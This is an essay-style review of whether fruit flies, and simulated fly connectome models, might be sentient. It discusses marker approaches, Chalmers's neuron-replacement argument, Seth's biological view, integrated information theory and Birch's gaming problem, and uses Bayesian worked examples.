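The comparison answers part of the objection by showing that blindsight does not make behavior worthless as evidence. But doctors can find out how often a fever means influenza by testing for the virus, and nobody has a corresponding test for experience in insects. Miller (2024) notes in *Why we should study animal consciousness* that psychologists have no direct access to any other mental process either. Researchers can define memory, for instance, by what it allows an animal to do, but they disagree about whether they can define experience that way.

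Birch's 2025 essay presents this disagreement as a conversation between three characters. The skeptic argues that a scientific explanation should cite only causes that researchers have independently shown to exist and to be capable of producing the effect. The moderate answers that we know from our own lives that experience exists and can cause behavior, as when someone returns to a museum because they enjoyed it. The skeptic rejects such first-person evidence in science, and the two do not reach agreement. Even if the moderate is right about people, the museum example does not show that enjoyment brings a fly back to a spinning disk.

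Klein and Barron, who think insects are conscious, also want more theory. They accept weighing markers as a way to judge whether an animal is conscious, but say it "will always feel wanting" without an account of how and why. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, argue that where consciousness may have evolved separately, as in birds, octopuses or insects, researchers can approach the question rigorously only with a well-defined account of what consciousness does. The circuits behind it in such animals may look nothing like ours. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* argues instead that no general theory is attainable and that looking for one can get in the way of research on markers.

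### How likely a "realistic possibility" is

The declaration gives no probability threshold, so a reader can't tell whether a 1 percent chance of experience would count, or what evidence would take an animal off the list. The organizers' supporting document requires the chance to be high enough to deserve research and consideration in policy. This makes sense for a statement meant to influence decisions, but two people could agree on every fact about flies and still disagree about whether the possibility is realistic, because they differ on how much caution is warranted.

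It is also unclear what would count as evidence against consciousness in an animal. Some researchers hold that missing markers make consciousness less likely, while others hold that their absence shows nothing. *Can a marker approach exclude?* attributes part of this dispute to how researchers choose markers. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News, researchers may derive markers from a theory, from similarity to humans or from a supposed function of consciousness, and the choice affects what a missing marker shows.

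Andrews herself doubts that markers can separate conscious animals from those that aren't. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarizes her argument that even nematodes have some markers, and that we don't know enough to say which nervous systems are too simple for consciousness. She would use markers to study how animals are conscious rather than which ones are. On that view, the marker method can't produce a negative result for flies, so a positive result is less informative than it seems.

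Impact Ethics' *The NY Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) calls the third claim good but vague ethics, and points out that it already follows from long-established rules for using as few laboratory animals as possible and sparing them unnecessary suffering.

### What the signatures show

The declaration refers to "wide agreement", and Lau asked who agreed. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear, doubts the evidence for consciousness even in rodents. Lau also disliked the use of a public event and media coverage in place of peer review. Two days after the launch, a group of dissenters issued *The Vienna Declaration on The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024), which argued that the signatories had inherited a confused concept from Descartes, who placed colors and sounds in the mind.

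Andrews says the declaration was meant to find out whether a scientific consensus exists. The signatures are some evidence of one, but the organizers invited people to sign if they already agreed, so the total doesn't show how many experts read the declaration and declined. A survey of the whole field would have measured that. Expert agreement is also only as reliable as the studies it is based on. The declaration is better evidence that insect sentience has become a respectable hypothesis than that insects are sentient.

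### The evidence in 2025

In November 2025, Chittka and colleagues published a broader review of insects that covered five areas. They concluded that the evidence points to an "increasing probability", though not certainty, of some form of subjective experience.

On emotion, they cite male flies that seek out alcohol after researchers deprive them of mating, and bumblebees that reject safe flowers after a robotic spider has trapped them on others. On distinguishing self from other, they report that large bumblebees avoid gaps that smaller ones fly through, which suggests that a bee takes its own size into account. Honeybees opt out of difficult choices, which could mean they know when they are unsure, but they may have learned to opt out from past rewards and punishments.

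What an experiment on prediction shows about awareness can depend on its design. A fly's brain responds when a flash of one color interrupts a series of another, but unconscious people show the same kind of response to an unexpected sound. In people, noticing a break in a longer pattern seems to require awareness. For example, someone might repeatedly hear three identical tones followed by a different one, and then hear four identical tones. At the time of the review, nobody had tested whether flies respond to this kind of break.

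Chittka and colleagues report rhythmic activity of 20 to 30 cycles per second in the central complex when flies attend to a new object, similar to rhythms in an alert human brain. They also discuss the idea that active sleep keeps the fly's brain good at prediction, as dreaming sleep may do in people. They accept that similar brain rhythms do not prove similar experiences, and that nobody can tell whether flies dream.

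They also answer the objection that a robot without feelings could do all of this. They point out that engineers can build a machine that recognizes faces, but this doesn't show whether people recognize faces consciously. And if insects can learn, pay attention and behave flexibly without experience, it is hard to explain why humans needed experience to do the same things. The second argument is a problem for anyone who thinks consciousness evolved for those purposes. It is weaker against someone who thinks evolution solved the same problems in more than one way, or that experience in humans does something else.

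The organizers expect the evidence to keep growing. SciTechDaily reports their suggestion that "realistic possibility" may in time give way to more confident wording.

### Simulated animals

The declaration covers only animals, and neither its three claims nor the supporting document mentions simulated animals. In their *Science* essay, the organizers touch on artificial systems in a remark about language models, where they warn against applying a marker of consciousness from one kind of system to another.

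Anyone extending their reasoning to a simulated fly would first have to explain why a marker of sentience should still count as evidence there. If a living fly protects a wound, nobody designed it to look as if it were in pain, but a programmer can add wound-tending to a simulation directly or train a controller on recordings of flies that do it. The marker would be some evidence of sentience only if it arose from the copied circuits without such help, and current models are far from achieving that. In Minnick and colleagues' simulation, the program supplied even the punishment signal.

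Birch's masking test also could not, on its own, show that a simulated bee feels anything. In the test, an accurate simulation should lose the same abilities as a real bee, whether or not it has experiences. Researchers could infer experience from that result only with the additional premise that the right processing produces experience in a computer as well as in living tissue. Birch does not supply this premise in his 2020 paper. When he considers what his approach might one day show about the mechanism of consciousness, he limits the conclusion to "living biological organisms".

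Some of the same people have turned back to theory to assess artificial systems in general. In 2026 a group that included Birch, Chalmers and Klein proposed assessing AI systems by looking for internal features that are important in theories of consciousness, so the answer for any system depends on which theories the assessor takes seriously.

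## What a simulated fly would possess

Builders can program or train almost any behavior into a virtual fly, so it matters where each behavior comes from. The table compares six findings from living flies with Eon's virtual fly, the untrained connectome of Minnick and colleagues, and the fly body that Brunton's team connected to a worm's nervous system. "Untested" means the model contains relevant circuits but nobody has checked whether they reproduce the finding.

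| Marker | Living fly | Eon's fly | Untrained connectome | Worm-brained fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central model of the moving body | Partly shown | Untested | Untested | Absent |
| Learned avoidance | Shown | Absent | Partly reproduced, partly supplied by the builders | Absent |
| Lasting sensitivity after injury | Shown | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Shown | Untested | Untested | Absent |
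| Play-like behavior | Shown in some flies | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Changing internal states | Shown | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The table omits the behaviors that make virtual flies look alive, such as walking, feeding and cleaning off dust, because they are not markers of sentience.

Learned avoidance in the untrained connectome comes closest to a reproduced marker of sentience. The synapses that weakened exist in the real wiring, in the regions where living flies learn. Minnick and colleagues supplied the rule for weakening them, the punishment, and the turn away from the odor. They also chose the learning rate, but above a threshold they got almost the same aversion across an 800-fold range of rates.

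Both connectome models contain a central complex, but neither team has reported whether the compass in it works while the simulated body moves. To test this, researchers could turn the fly beside a landmark, look for a patch of activity moving around the ring, and then remove the landmark. The untrained connectome might well fail, because it receives input only about odors and looming objects and gets no signals from the legs about its own movement. Success with one map might also not carry over to another, since *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* reports that trained models of the compass break when researchers switch between reconstructions of the circuit. The worm's network must carry some information about the fly's posture, or the decoder could not use it to walk, but that is far less than a record of where the body is relative to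 its surroundings.

A living fly becomes oversensitive after losing a leg because inhibitory neurons in its nerve cord die. Eon's simulated fly has no nerve cord. The untrained connectome model includes one but has no mechanism for neurons to die. Researchers could delete the inhibitory neurons and see whether weaker signals from the nociceptors then triggered an escape. This would be a useful test of the mechanism, although the researchers would be adding the effect of the injury by hand.

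Trade-offs are harder to judge, because both models can resolve a conflict between two signals. With sugar alone, the feeding neuron in the untrained connectome fired 1.9 times a second. A moderate bitter signal cut this to 0.76, and a strong one almost silenced the neuron. But weighing two tastes this way requires no memory, whereas the bees that accepted heat for better sugar relied on their memory of which feeder was which. Neither model has been tested on a choice between harm and reward.

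A thirsty fly extends its proboscis toward water. Water activates the feeding neuron in the 2024 brain model but not in the untrained connectome, and neither model has an internal state of thirst that could change its response. Minnick and colleagues found that background activity can reverse the effect of a command. When they activated a group of threat-response neurons, the simulated fly sped up if its smell receptors were silent and slowed down if they were active. A real fly's reactions also depend on its state, but the researchers set the simulated fly's background activity, and it had nothing to do with the fly's needs. A living fly's state can even lead it to harm itself. Fitch and colleagues mention that flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol, which shortens their lives.

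### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose that living flies do feel pain. According to functionalism, a mental state depends on what the parts of a system do, whatever they are made of, so a good enough silicon copy of a fly would feel pain too. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a version of this view. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

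Chalmers defines a system's functional organization as its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on earlier states and on input. He claims that any two systems with the same organization have the same experiences, as long as the organization is described in enough detail to determine how the system would behave in any situation. For brains, he thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

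His main argument imagines replacing a person's brain bit by bit:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, with the same organization, has no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace the person's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the person's behavior never changes.
3. By the end, the person's experience must have disappeared, either all at once or gradually.
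4. If it disappeared all at once, a single neuron would have made all the difference. No known law of nature has such a sudden break.
5. If it faded, someone halfway through the process might watch a basketball game, see only a dull pink, and sincerely insist that the uniforms were bright red.
6. It is implausible that a conscious person who reasons perfectly well could be so wrong about their own experience. The silicon copy therefore probably has experiences after all.

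A second thought experiment is meant to show that the copy's experiences would also be the same kind as the original's. Surgeons install a silicon backup for part of a person's brain, with a switch between the two. If the silicon produced blue experiences where the neurons produced red ones, the person's experience of an apple would change color each time someone flipped the switch. The person would never notice, because the brain's processing would continue as before.

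Chalmers presents these as arguments about what is plausible and grants that an opponent can accept the strange consequences. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen outlines a reply that assumes conscious brain activity is holistic, meaning roughly that it works as a whole and not as a sum of contributions from separate neurons. He considers the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his reply.

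The argument is weaker for a fly than for a person. Step 5 is implausible only if the subject can form judgments about its own experience, and Chalmers limits the point to beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication". A fly presumably has no opinion about how vivid its pain is, so if the pain faded as chips replaced its neurons, the fly would not be mistaken about anything. The second thought experiment has the same problem because it depends on a subject who ought to notice a change.

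A functionalist can still argue that if chips could sustain human pain, it would be odd if they could not sustain a fly's. This extension is reasonable, but it depends on first accepting the argument about people.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to sentience in existing simulations, because they don't have the fly's organization. They leave out electrical synapses and most of the effects of neuromodulators, and they treat each neuron as a single point. Chalmers also says that glial cells, the brain's support cells, would count as components if they affected processing. They do in flies, where glial cells called astrocytes help produce the sensitivity that follows an amputation. The untrained connectome contains 6,281 glial cells, but the model treats them as ordinary neurons with almost no synapses. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't apply to these simulations.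 This doesn't show that they lack experience, because the principle gives only a sufficient condition for a copy to share the original's experience.

### If experience requires a living body

*The Mythology of Conscious AI*, an essay by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, received the Berggruen Prize in 2025. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* summarizes its thesis as the claim that consciousness belongs to living systems and not to computation. Seth rejects the setup of the replacement argument because a neuron has to keep itself alive as well as send signals, and he doubts anyone can separate the two functions and give only the signaling to a chip.

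Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. If silicon can't do everything that matters in a neuron, he says, then no silicon copy has the same organization, and his principle doesn't apply to it. So he and Seth could both be right. They would then disagree mainly about whether a chip could ever do everything that matters in a neuron, and whether keeping the cell alive is part of what matters.

On Seth's view, a fly's hunger is part of how it keeps its body alive. Eon's simulated fly has a detailed body but no metabolism, so it can't starve. A programmer could add a number that falls as the fly walks and rises when it eats, and let it influence the brain model. That might make the behavior much more realistic, but the program would still not be keeping anything alive.

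Seth's view fits the close connection between feelings and bodily needs in people, but the evidence for it is limited. Every system known to be conscious is alive, is made of cells and has a nervous system, so human and animal cases alone can't show which of these features are necessary for experience.

A commenter on the forum essay *The conscious nematode* takes an intermediate position, arguing that a simulated worm's moral significance would approach a real worm's as the simulation included more of its components. Citing Seth, the commenter says that reproducing behavior perfectly would not be enough and that some of the underlying mechanisms may matter too. But on a strict version of Seth's view, describing metabolism in more detail would not count in a simulation's favor.

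### If the computer's own structure counts

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, leads to a different objection. According to the theory, a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of this. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a system as large as a fly's brain, and the theory is controversial.

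According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, so the theory applies to the computer rather than the program. In a living fly, neurons affect each other directly through a dense network with many loops. In a simulation, the neurons are numbers in memory that processors retrieve and update. The circuits have the same layout whether the computer is simulating a fly or running a spreadsheet. Supporters of the theory think that ordinary computers have very little integrated information, so even a perfect simulation of a fly would feel almost nothing.

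The same simulated fly might have experiences on different hardware. Engineers could build a machine with a separate electronic component for each neuron and physical connections that follow the connectome. It might behave exactly like the program on a laptop but have a much higher Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. It would still lack a living body, which Seth argues consciousness may require.

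Chalmers and supporters of integrated information theory agree that causal organization matters, but they disagree about whether a program can have the organization of the brain it simulates. Chalmers, who thinks it can, imagines a single person who does the work of every neuron in turn and records their states on paper. If the marks preserve the brain's causal organization, he says, his arguments suggest that the system has experiences. A processor that updates a list of simulated neurons works in a similar way.

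### Would a simulated central complex be enough?

Barron and Klein's midbrain argument starts from what a brain region does, so a simulated central complex that did the same thing might seem to have experience. Klein and Barron use the term "phenomenal interface" for the process that estimates the value of possible actions. They expect the correct description of this process to be about information, so they say their theory "is not bound to biological systems".

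Klein and Barron add that a system must also carry out the process "in the right way". Some artificial networks learn to choose actions, but their signals mostly run in one direction, while the insect circuits contain many loops. They call it an open, empirical question whether any non-biological system carries out the process, and they are not confident that extensions of current systems would.

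A connectome model has a better claim to sentience than a cleaning robot, because it copies the insect's own neural loops. But current models face little of the problem that the process is supposed to solve, which is comparing actions that serve different needs. The untrained connectome seeks odors, and its program turns the mushroom body's output into a single number for steering. Eon's fly can switch between walking, grooming and feeding, but it has no hunger or fatigue to make one of them more urgent.

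A future model could include such needs. Researchers would still struggle to apply the theory because, according to Klein and Barron, the exact form of the process is unknown. They want a description general enough to cover bees, mice, and both sighted and blind people. The theory allows for a sentient simulation, but researchers can't use it to recognize one until someone provides that description.

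### How people reacted to the virtual flies

The day before Eon published its technical account, Braathen (2026) raised the moral question in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. Braathen understood that Eon had fully copied a fly's brain, so in theory the copy should feel pleasure and pain. If so, running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions might increase the world's welfare.

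One commenter, akash, leaned toward yes and thought simulations might spare billions of laboratory flies. After reading Eon's account, akash became much less confident, because the model leaves out so much of a real neuron and has almost no learning or internal state. Another commenter, Mo Putera, agreed that the model was not a whole-brain emulation. Putera quoted critics who said the claim to have uploaded a fly reached millions of people, while a careful technical post might reach a few hundred neuroscientists.

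Braathen's proposal also assumes that builders know how to give a simulated fly a good life. In Asis's whole-brain model, sugar did not activate the dopamine neurons that signal reward. In a virtual world full of sugar, such a fly might extend its proboscis without even having the brain activity that accompanies reward in a living fly.

By September, the jokes about the virtual flies included cryptocurrencies, a fly made into a day trader, and a Reddit user's suggestion that the builders were torturing a fly. Mineault answered flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that nobody had uploaded a fly. His evidence is that most of the demonstrations do not connect sensation to movement through the fly's wiring. This gap is a good reason to deny that a fly is playing the games, but it does not settle whether the network has experiences, since a dreaming person is conscious with little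 input or movement. His conclusion is still reasonable because none of the theories discussed here gives a reason to think that such crude models feel anything.

Webb also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but, unlike Mineault, finds the demonstrations troubling, mainly because the people making them show so little respect for where the wiring came from. If people treat a fly's connectome as a toy, they may later do the same with a cat's or a human baby's. Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop and calls the fly an easy case, given how many flies have already died for science. Instead, Webb proposes that people begin to practice respect and gratitude, even in small ways. This concern doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, since careless habits could matter later even if today's simulations feel nothing.

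### Birch's test for an emulated insect

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if enough is known to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. A system that does not meet both conditions may still be an "investigation priority". Birch classes adult insects as sentience candidates, and insect larvae and nematodes as investigation priorities.

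Birch began to take artificial sentience seriously because of OpenWorm, a project that started in 2011 and aims to reproduce every neuron of *C. elegans* in software. In 2014 the team connected an early version to a Lego robot, which stopped when its sonar "nose" detected an object. Birch expected the simulation to reproduce the worm's full behavior soon, but it did not, partly because a connectome leaves out details that affect behavior. Some of the worm's processing takes place inside single cells. One neuron helps the worm steer by combining signals about head position and odor strength in different parts of the same fiber. A model that treats each neuron as a point can't reproduce this.

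Birch would consider a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect a sentience candidate if it showed the same pattern of behavior that makes the living insect one. He accepts that sentience might depend on details too small to affect behavior. But he thinks it is also a realistic possibility that copying everything needed for the behavior would copy sentience, and that people should take precautions against that risk. This claim is weaker than Chalmers's because it concerns how to act under uncertainty.

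No current simulation comes close to meeting this condition. The table contains only one partly reproduced marker, but flies are sentience candidates because of a much wider range of evidence.

Birch also explains why behavior deliberately built into a system should count for little as evidence of sentience. Engineers at Imperial College London made a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A grimace is good evidence of pain in a person but not in the robot, because someone programmed the robot to copy people. Birch calls this the gaming problem. It is most serious for language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing about feelings. He thinks it does not arise for a neuron-by-neuron emulation, because nobody has trained it to look sentient.

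If modelers tune an emulation until it shows a marker of sentience, much as Shiu and colleagues tuned the synapses in their model to get a response to sugar, the marker becomes much weaker evidence.

Birch imagines simulated animals about as complex as a fruit fly, evolving for thousands of generations in a realistic virtual world. If they began to tend injuries, avoid places where they had been hurt and weigh harm against reward, he would consider them sentience candidates, because they would not have copied these behaviors from an insect. Park's simulated flies also evolved, but only to find food.

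Birch worries that people will go on treating such systems as "playthings" after they become sentience candidates. Emulated animals could replace living ones in experiments, as akash hoped, but if the emulations were sentient, researchers could cause far more suffering by experimenting on them without limit. Birch proposes requiring a license for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. License holders would have to follow a code of practice, which would include being open about their work.

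A company trying to emulate whole brains would be an obvious candidate for such a license. Eon Systems says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation or upload is, and plans to ask for comments. The framework would be useful for Birch's test only if it recorded which behaviors come from the copied brain and which the builders added.

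## Why a successful fly model is a weak test of consciousness

A record of which behaviors come from the copied brain would make a simulated fly easier to judge. But nobody knows whether living flies feel anything, so the same doubt would apply to even a perfect copy.

For a copy to feel something, living flies must feel something, and the copy must keep whatever makes them feel it. Call the first condition $F$ and the second $D$. If the model can feel only when flies do, then

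$$P(\text{model feels}) = P(F) \times P(D \mid F)$$

where $P(F)$ is the probability that flies feel, and $P(D \mid F)$ is the probability that the model keeps what matters, supposing that flies do feel. The second probability can be at most 1, so the model is never more likely to feel than the fly is. $P(F)$ is therefore a ceiling. Better behavior from the model can't raise it unless that behavior is itself evidence that living flies feel.

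Birch accepts much the same limit without using algebra. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that sentience is more likely in a biological system than in its software emulation. In *The Edge of Sentience*, he says that even a complete emulation of the nematode would not be a sentience candidate, because the nematode itself isn't one.

The formula assumes that the model could not have experiences in any other way. This is reasonable for a copy, since its resemblance to the fly is the main reason to suspect that it feels anything. The assumption would not hold for the simulated animals that Birch imagines evolving inside a computer, because they are not copies of any living animal.

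### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration only, that $P(F)$ is 0.3 and $P(D \mid F)$ is 0.2. Before anyone tests the model, the chance that it feels is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06.

The model then succeeds at some behavior, such as walking to an odor. Suppose that success has a probability of 0.9 if the model keeps what matters and 0.6 if it doesn't, and that success is equally likely whether or not flies feel. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model keeps what matters, supposing that flies feel, becomes

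$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 0.27$$

The chance that the model feels rises to 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08. The chance that flies feel stays at 0.3, because the success was equally likely whether or not they do.

The size of the change depends on how easily a model could succeed without keeping what matters:

| Kind of test | Success if the model keeps what matters | Success if it doesn't | Chance that the model feels after success | After failure |
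|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat demanding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Easy for any model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Hard for a wrong model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Realistic walking probably belongs in the second row, since even a worm's nervous system can drive a simulated fly's legs once a decoder has been trained on its activity. In the first row, failure changes the estimate more than success does, because success was likely either way.

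If each success were separate evidence, five successes on tests like the first would raise the chance to about 0.20 and ten to 0.28, but no number of them would raise it past 0.3. In practice, successes often share a cause. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly found odors in nine arenas, but it used the same turning rule and almost the same signal from its mushroom body in all of them, so the nine results are closer to one success than to nine.

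Someone persuaded by Klein and Barron might set $P(F)$ at 0.9, and someone persuaded by Key might set it at 0.01. With the other numbers unchanged, the same success would leave the first person at about 0.25 and the second at about 0.003, so most of their disagreement about the simulated fly comes from their disagreement about the living one.

### Why success cannot show which details matter

Modelers can find out which biological details a behavior needs by leaving some out and seeing whether the behavior survives. By this measure, finding odors needs few of them. A large neuron called APL normally inhibits the fly's Kenyon cells, which keeps their response to odors sparse. The software that predicts transmitters misclassified this neuron, so in Minnick and colleagues' model it excites them. The model's Kenyon cells also have about 37 outgoing synaptic links each, compared with about 200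 in an earlier map of another fly. The simulated fly still reached 95 percent of the odor sources. In a smaller arena with three sources, it reached an average of 2.5 even after the researchers randomly deleted 20 percent of a large pool of neurons.

Suppose that researchers went on removing details, and the fly went on finding odors. They would have learned that the behavior doesn't depend on those details. They would not know whether experience does, because three different situations would look the same to them:

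- Flies feel, and the missing details make no difference to what they feel.
- Flies feel, but the model lost that experience along with the details, while its behavior continued.
- Flies feel nothing, so the model had no experience to lose.

In the third situation, the experiment does not test for experience. Adding detail to the model has the same problem, because it might make the model reproduce fly behavior more accurately without bringing it any closer to feeling something.

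However well the model performs, it therefore does not settle disagreements about which details are necessary. Birch asked on 80,000 Hours how finely a copy must reproduce a brain's computations. Reproducing their general type might be enough, or the copy might also need every process inside individual neurons. Evers, in *To understand sentience in AI first understand it in animals*, argues that Birch and Andrews have not adequately addressed the change from carbon to silicon. If experience requires living tissue, then $P(D \mid F)$ is zero for any program, even one that behaves perfectly.

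### Whether a simple model discredits a marker

According to Birch, opponents of insect consciousness use the robot argument that if a machine can show the same behavior as an insect and feels nothing, the behavior is no evidence that the insect feels. A skeptic might extend this argument to simulated flies and say that, since a connectome model can learn to avoid an odor, learned avoidance should no longer count as a marker of sentience.

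This argument assumes that the model feels nothing. That is a safe assumption about a three-line script, but it needs support when the model is a copy of a fly's wiring. In the worked example, the chance that the untested model feels nothing is 0.94. Of this, 0.70 comes from the possibility that flies feel nothing, and 0.24 from the possibility that flies feel but the model lacks whatever makes them feel. About three quarters of the confidence in the assumption therefore comes from doubting that flies feel, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

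A skeptic can avoid this circularity by choosing a cruder machine that nobody suspects of feeling anything. But the cruder the machine, the less likely it is that the insect produces the behavior in the same way. Such a machine would show that the behavior is possible without feeling, but it would be little evidence that the insect lacks feeling.

Markers of sentience are meant to be evidence rather than proof, so one counterexample doesn't refute them. Their value depends on how often nervous systems that feel nothing produce them, and a machine built to show them is a poor guide to that. Overgaard argues that completely unconscious perception and thought seem to be rare in people, although he acknowledges that this is controversial. If he is right, machines may lead us to overestimate how much animals can do without experience. But unconscious perception and thought might still be common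 in insects.

Simple models can still weaken a marker by showing an easy way to produce it. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly at first avoided an odor even when the punishment had come without it, because most of its Kenyon cells never stopped firing. Someone who saw only the avoidance would have concluded that the fly had learned about the odor. Minnick and colleagues predict that a living fly whose Kenyon cells were active without an odor would also avoid an odor that had not accompanied the punishment. If experiments confirm this, avoidance will count as learning about an odor only when researchers have also tested punishment alone. That would make the marker more demanding but would not discredit it.

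### The gaming problem

In an essay carried by York University's news site YFile (2023), Andrews and Birch imagine a robot rat that passes every test a real rat passes. They argue that its success would not by itself be good evidence of sentience, because it matters how the robot came to behave that way. This is the gaming problem, which the robotic patient's programmed grimace also illustrates.

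Birch compares this to his experience managing a small charity's finances. He looked for investment funds that excluded the companies with the largest fossil fuel reserves, and found oil and gas multinationals among those funds' biggest holdings. The companies had learned to meet the criteria without moving away from fossil fuels. Birch adds that a perfect score may even count against a company, since one that wasn't trying to impress anybody would probably not meet every criterion on an imperfect list.

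A system can game a test of consciousness without intending to deceive. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because its output described a deep fear of being turned off. Training on human writing would have led LaMDA to produce convincing descriptions of fear whether or not it felt any.

For the same reason, a copied marker adds no evidence. A marker supports sentience only if it is more likely in a system that feels than in one that doesn't. A virtual fly programmed to tend its wounds will do so whether or not it feels anything, as in the second row of the table. If a virtual fly is instead trained on recordings of real flies, its behavior only repeats the original observation and isn't a second piece of evidence.

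Copied wiring is different, and Birch makes an exception for neuron-by-neuron emulations. If a simulation of a fly's copied circuits produced wound-tending, that would be some evidence that the copy had kept something important. It would not be independent evidence that living flies feel, because the same wiring would have produced the behavior in both the fly and the copy, and running more such simulations would not change this.

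Living animals such as crabs do not have this problem, because they have not studied what people find persuasive. Researchers who work with animals more often have the opposite problem, because signs of feeling are hard to recognize in a body very different from their own.

### If experience helps an animal do something

A fly model's behavior would be a stronger test of consciousness if experience affects behavior. Birch's theory-light approach assumes that conscious perception makes certain kinds of learning easier. If so, a model without experience might do badly at those kinds of learning, and researchers could look for that failure.

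Changing one number in the worked example shows the effect. Suppose that flies feel and that feeling helps with the task, so a model without what matters for feeling succeeds with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6. If flies feel nothing, they must manage the task without experience, so the model's chance of success can stay at 0.66.

| Probability | Before the test | After success | After failure |
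|---|---|---|---|
| Flies feel | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| The model feels | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

A simulation that fails to reproduce fruit fly behavior could be better evidence of insect sentience than one that succeeds. Success makes it more likely that the model feels but less likely that flies do, because it suggests that the behavior may not require experience. This part of the skeptics' argument about simple machines is sound. Failure makes it more likely that flies feel, because they may have something useful that the model lacks.

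Models fail for many ordinary reasons. For example, the giant fiber in Minnick and colleagues' model could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron because the model was missing electrical synapses, an explanation that does not involve experience. A failure would be more interesting if it persisted after researchers had filled such gaps and affected only the tasks for which people need to be conscious of what they perceive. Walking is not a good candidate, since people constantly make small adjustments to their muscles without feeling them.

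Even if experience helps animals do certain tasks, a model's success at those tasks would not prove that it feels anything, because a program might calculate the effects of the process that helps animals without having any experience.

### Matching the activity inside the brain

Researchers can also compare the model's internal activity with recordings from living flies. This is usually a harder test than comparing movement, because many different patterns of activity can produce the same walk.

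In the odor experiments, the simulated fly found nearly every source even though its Kenyon cells failed at one of their main functions, distinguishing odors. When Minnick and colleagues presented two odors that activated entirely different groups of receptors, the most active 5 percent of Kenyon cells were 90 percent the same for both. This failure was immediately clear from a comparison with recordings from real flies, but not from the high navigation score.

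Correcting the fault also made the model's learning spread between similar odors, as it does in living flies, though nobody had aimed for this. The researchers trained the corrected model on one odor and measured how much its response to a second odor also weakened. When the two odors shared none of their five receptor channels, the second response weakened 13 percent as much as the first. When they shared four, it weakened 96 percent as much. In the uncorrected model, both responses weakened about equally however similar the odors were.

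A close match of this kind might belong in the third row of the first table, where success raises the chance that the model feels from 0.06 to 0.21. But what researchers choose to compare depends on their view of what experience requires. If experience depends on patterns of firing, then matching them is good evidence that the model has what experience requires. If it depends on the chemistry of living cells, as Seth's view suggests, a model could reproduce every spike and still not feel anything.

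### What a stronger test would look like

A more informative experiment would combine these ideas:

1. Researchers choose tasks that people can do only, or much more easily, when they consciously perceive the stimulus. One example is learning the delay between a tone and a puff of air.
2. They build the model without using the animal's results on those tasks, and write down beforehand what will count as success or failure.
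3. They give the animal and the model the same tasks and compare both behavior and neural activity. They also test models with shuffled wiring.
4. They apply to both a procedure meant to make perception unconscious, such as masking. The model should lose the same abilities as the animal and keep the same simpler ones.
5. They remove or restore one biological detail at a time, and record which details change the results.

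Minnick and colleagues wrote down their criteria beforehand and predicted that bitter taste would not suppress the feeding neuron in their model, because the most direct route between the two is mostly excitatory. Bitter taste suppressed it anyway, as it does in living flies. Builders are unlikely to have built in a result that they expected not to see.

The first step is harder because researchers have not yet shown that insects can do all of the relevant tasks. Birch describes an experiment in which bumblebees received a drop of sugar and then a second one 6, 12 or 36 seconds later. The bees waited longer to extend their mouthparts when the interval was longer, so they learned something about time. But the cue was itself a reward, unlike the neutral tone in the human experiments.

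Birch would also want the abilities to appear and disappear together in other circumstances, such as during development and aging, between individuals, and across species. A model of one adult fly can't test whether simulations reproduce this pattern, so modelers would need connectomes from many animals.

If a model passed every part of such a test, it would probably have kept the kind of processing that accompanies consciousness in people. $P(D \mid F)$, the probability that the model feels if a living fly does, might then be close to 1, which would make the model nearly as likely to feel as the fly, but no more likely. The simulation would have done little to show how likely the fly is to feel.

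### Why species that can report are a better starting point

For a healthy adult human, $P(F)$ is close to 1, so the ceiling it sets no longer matters. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about what a copy would have to keep to be conscious.

People's reports can also show when a measure of consciousness is wrong. Overgaard points out that tests based on correct answers assume people start answering correctly at the same point they start having the experience. But someone might guess correctly about a flash too faint to see, and only their report would reveal that they hadn't seen it.

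Medical cases show that behavior alone can mislead. Birch recounts that Kate Bainbridge developed inflammation of the brain at 26 and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, but after she recovered, she described the pain and fear she had felt during treatment that nobody had explained to her.

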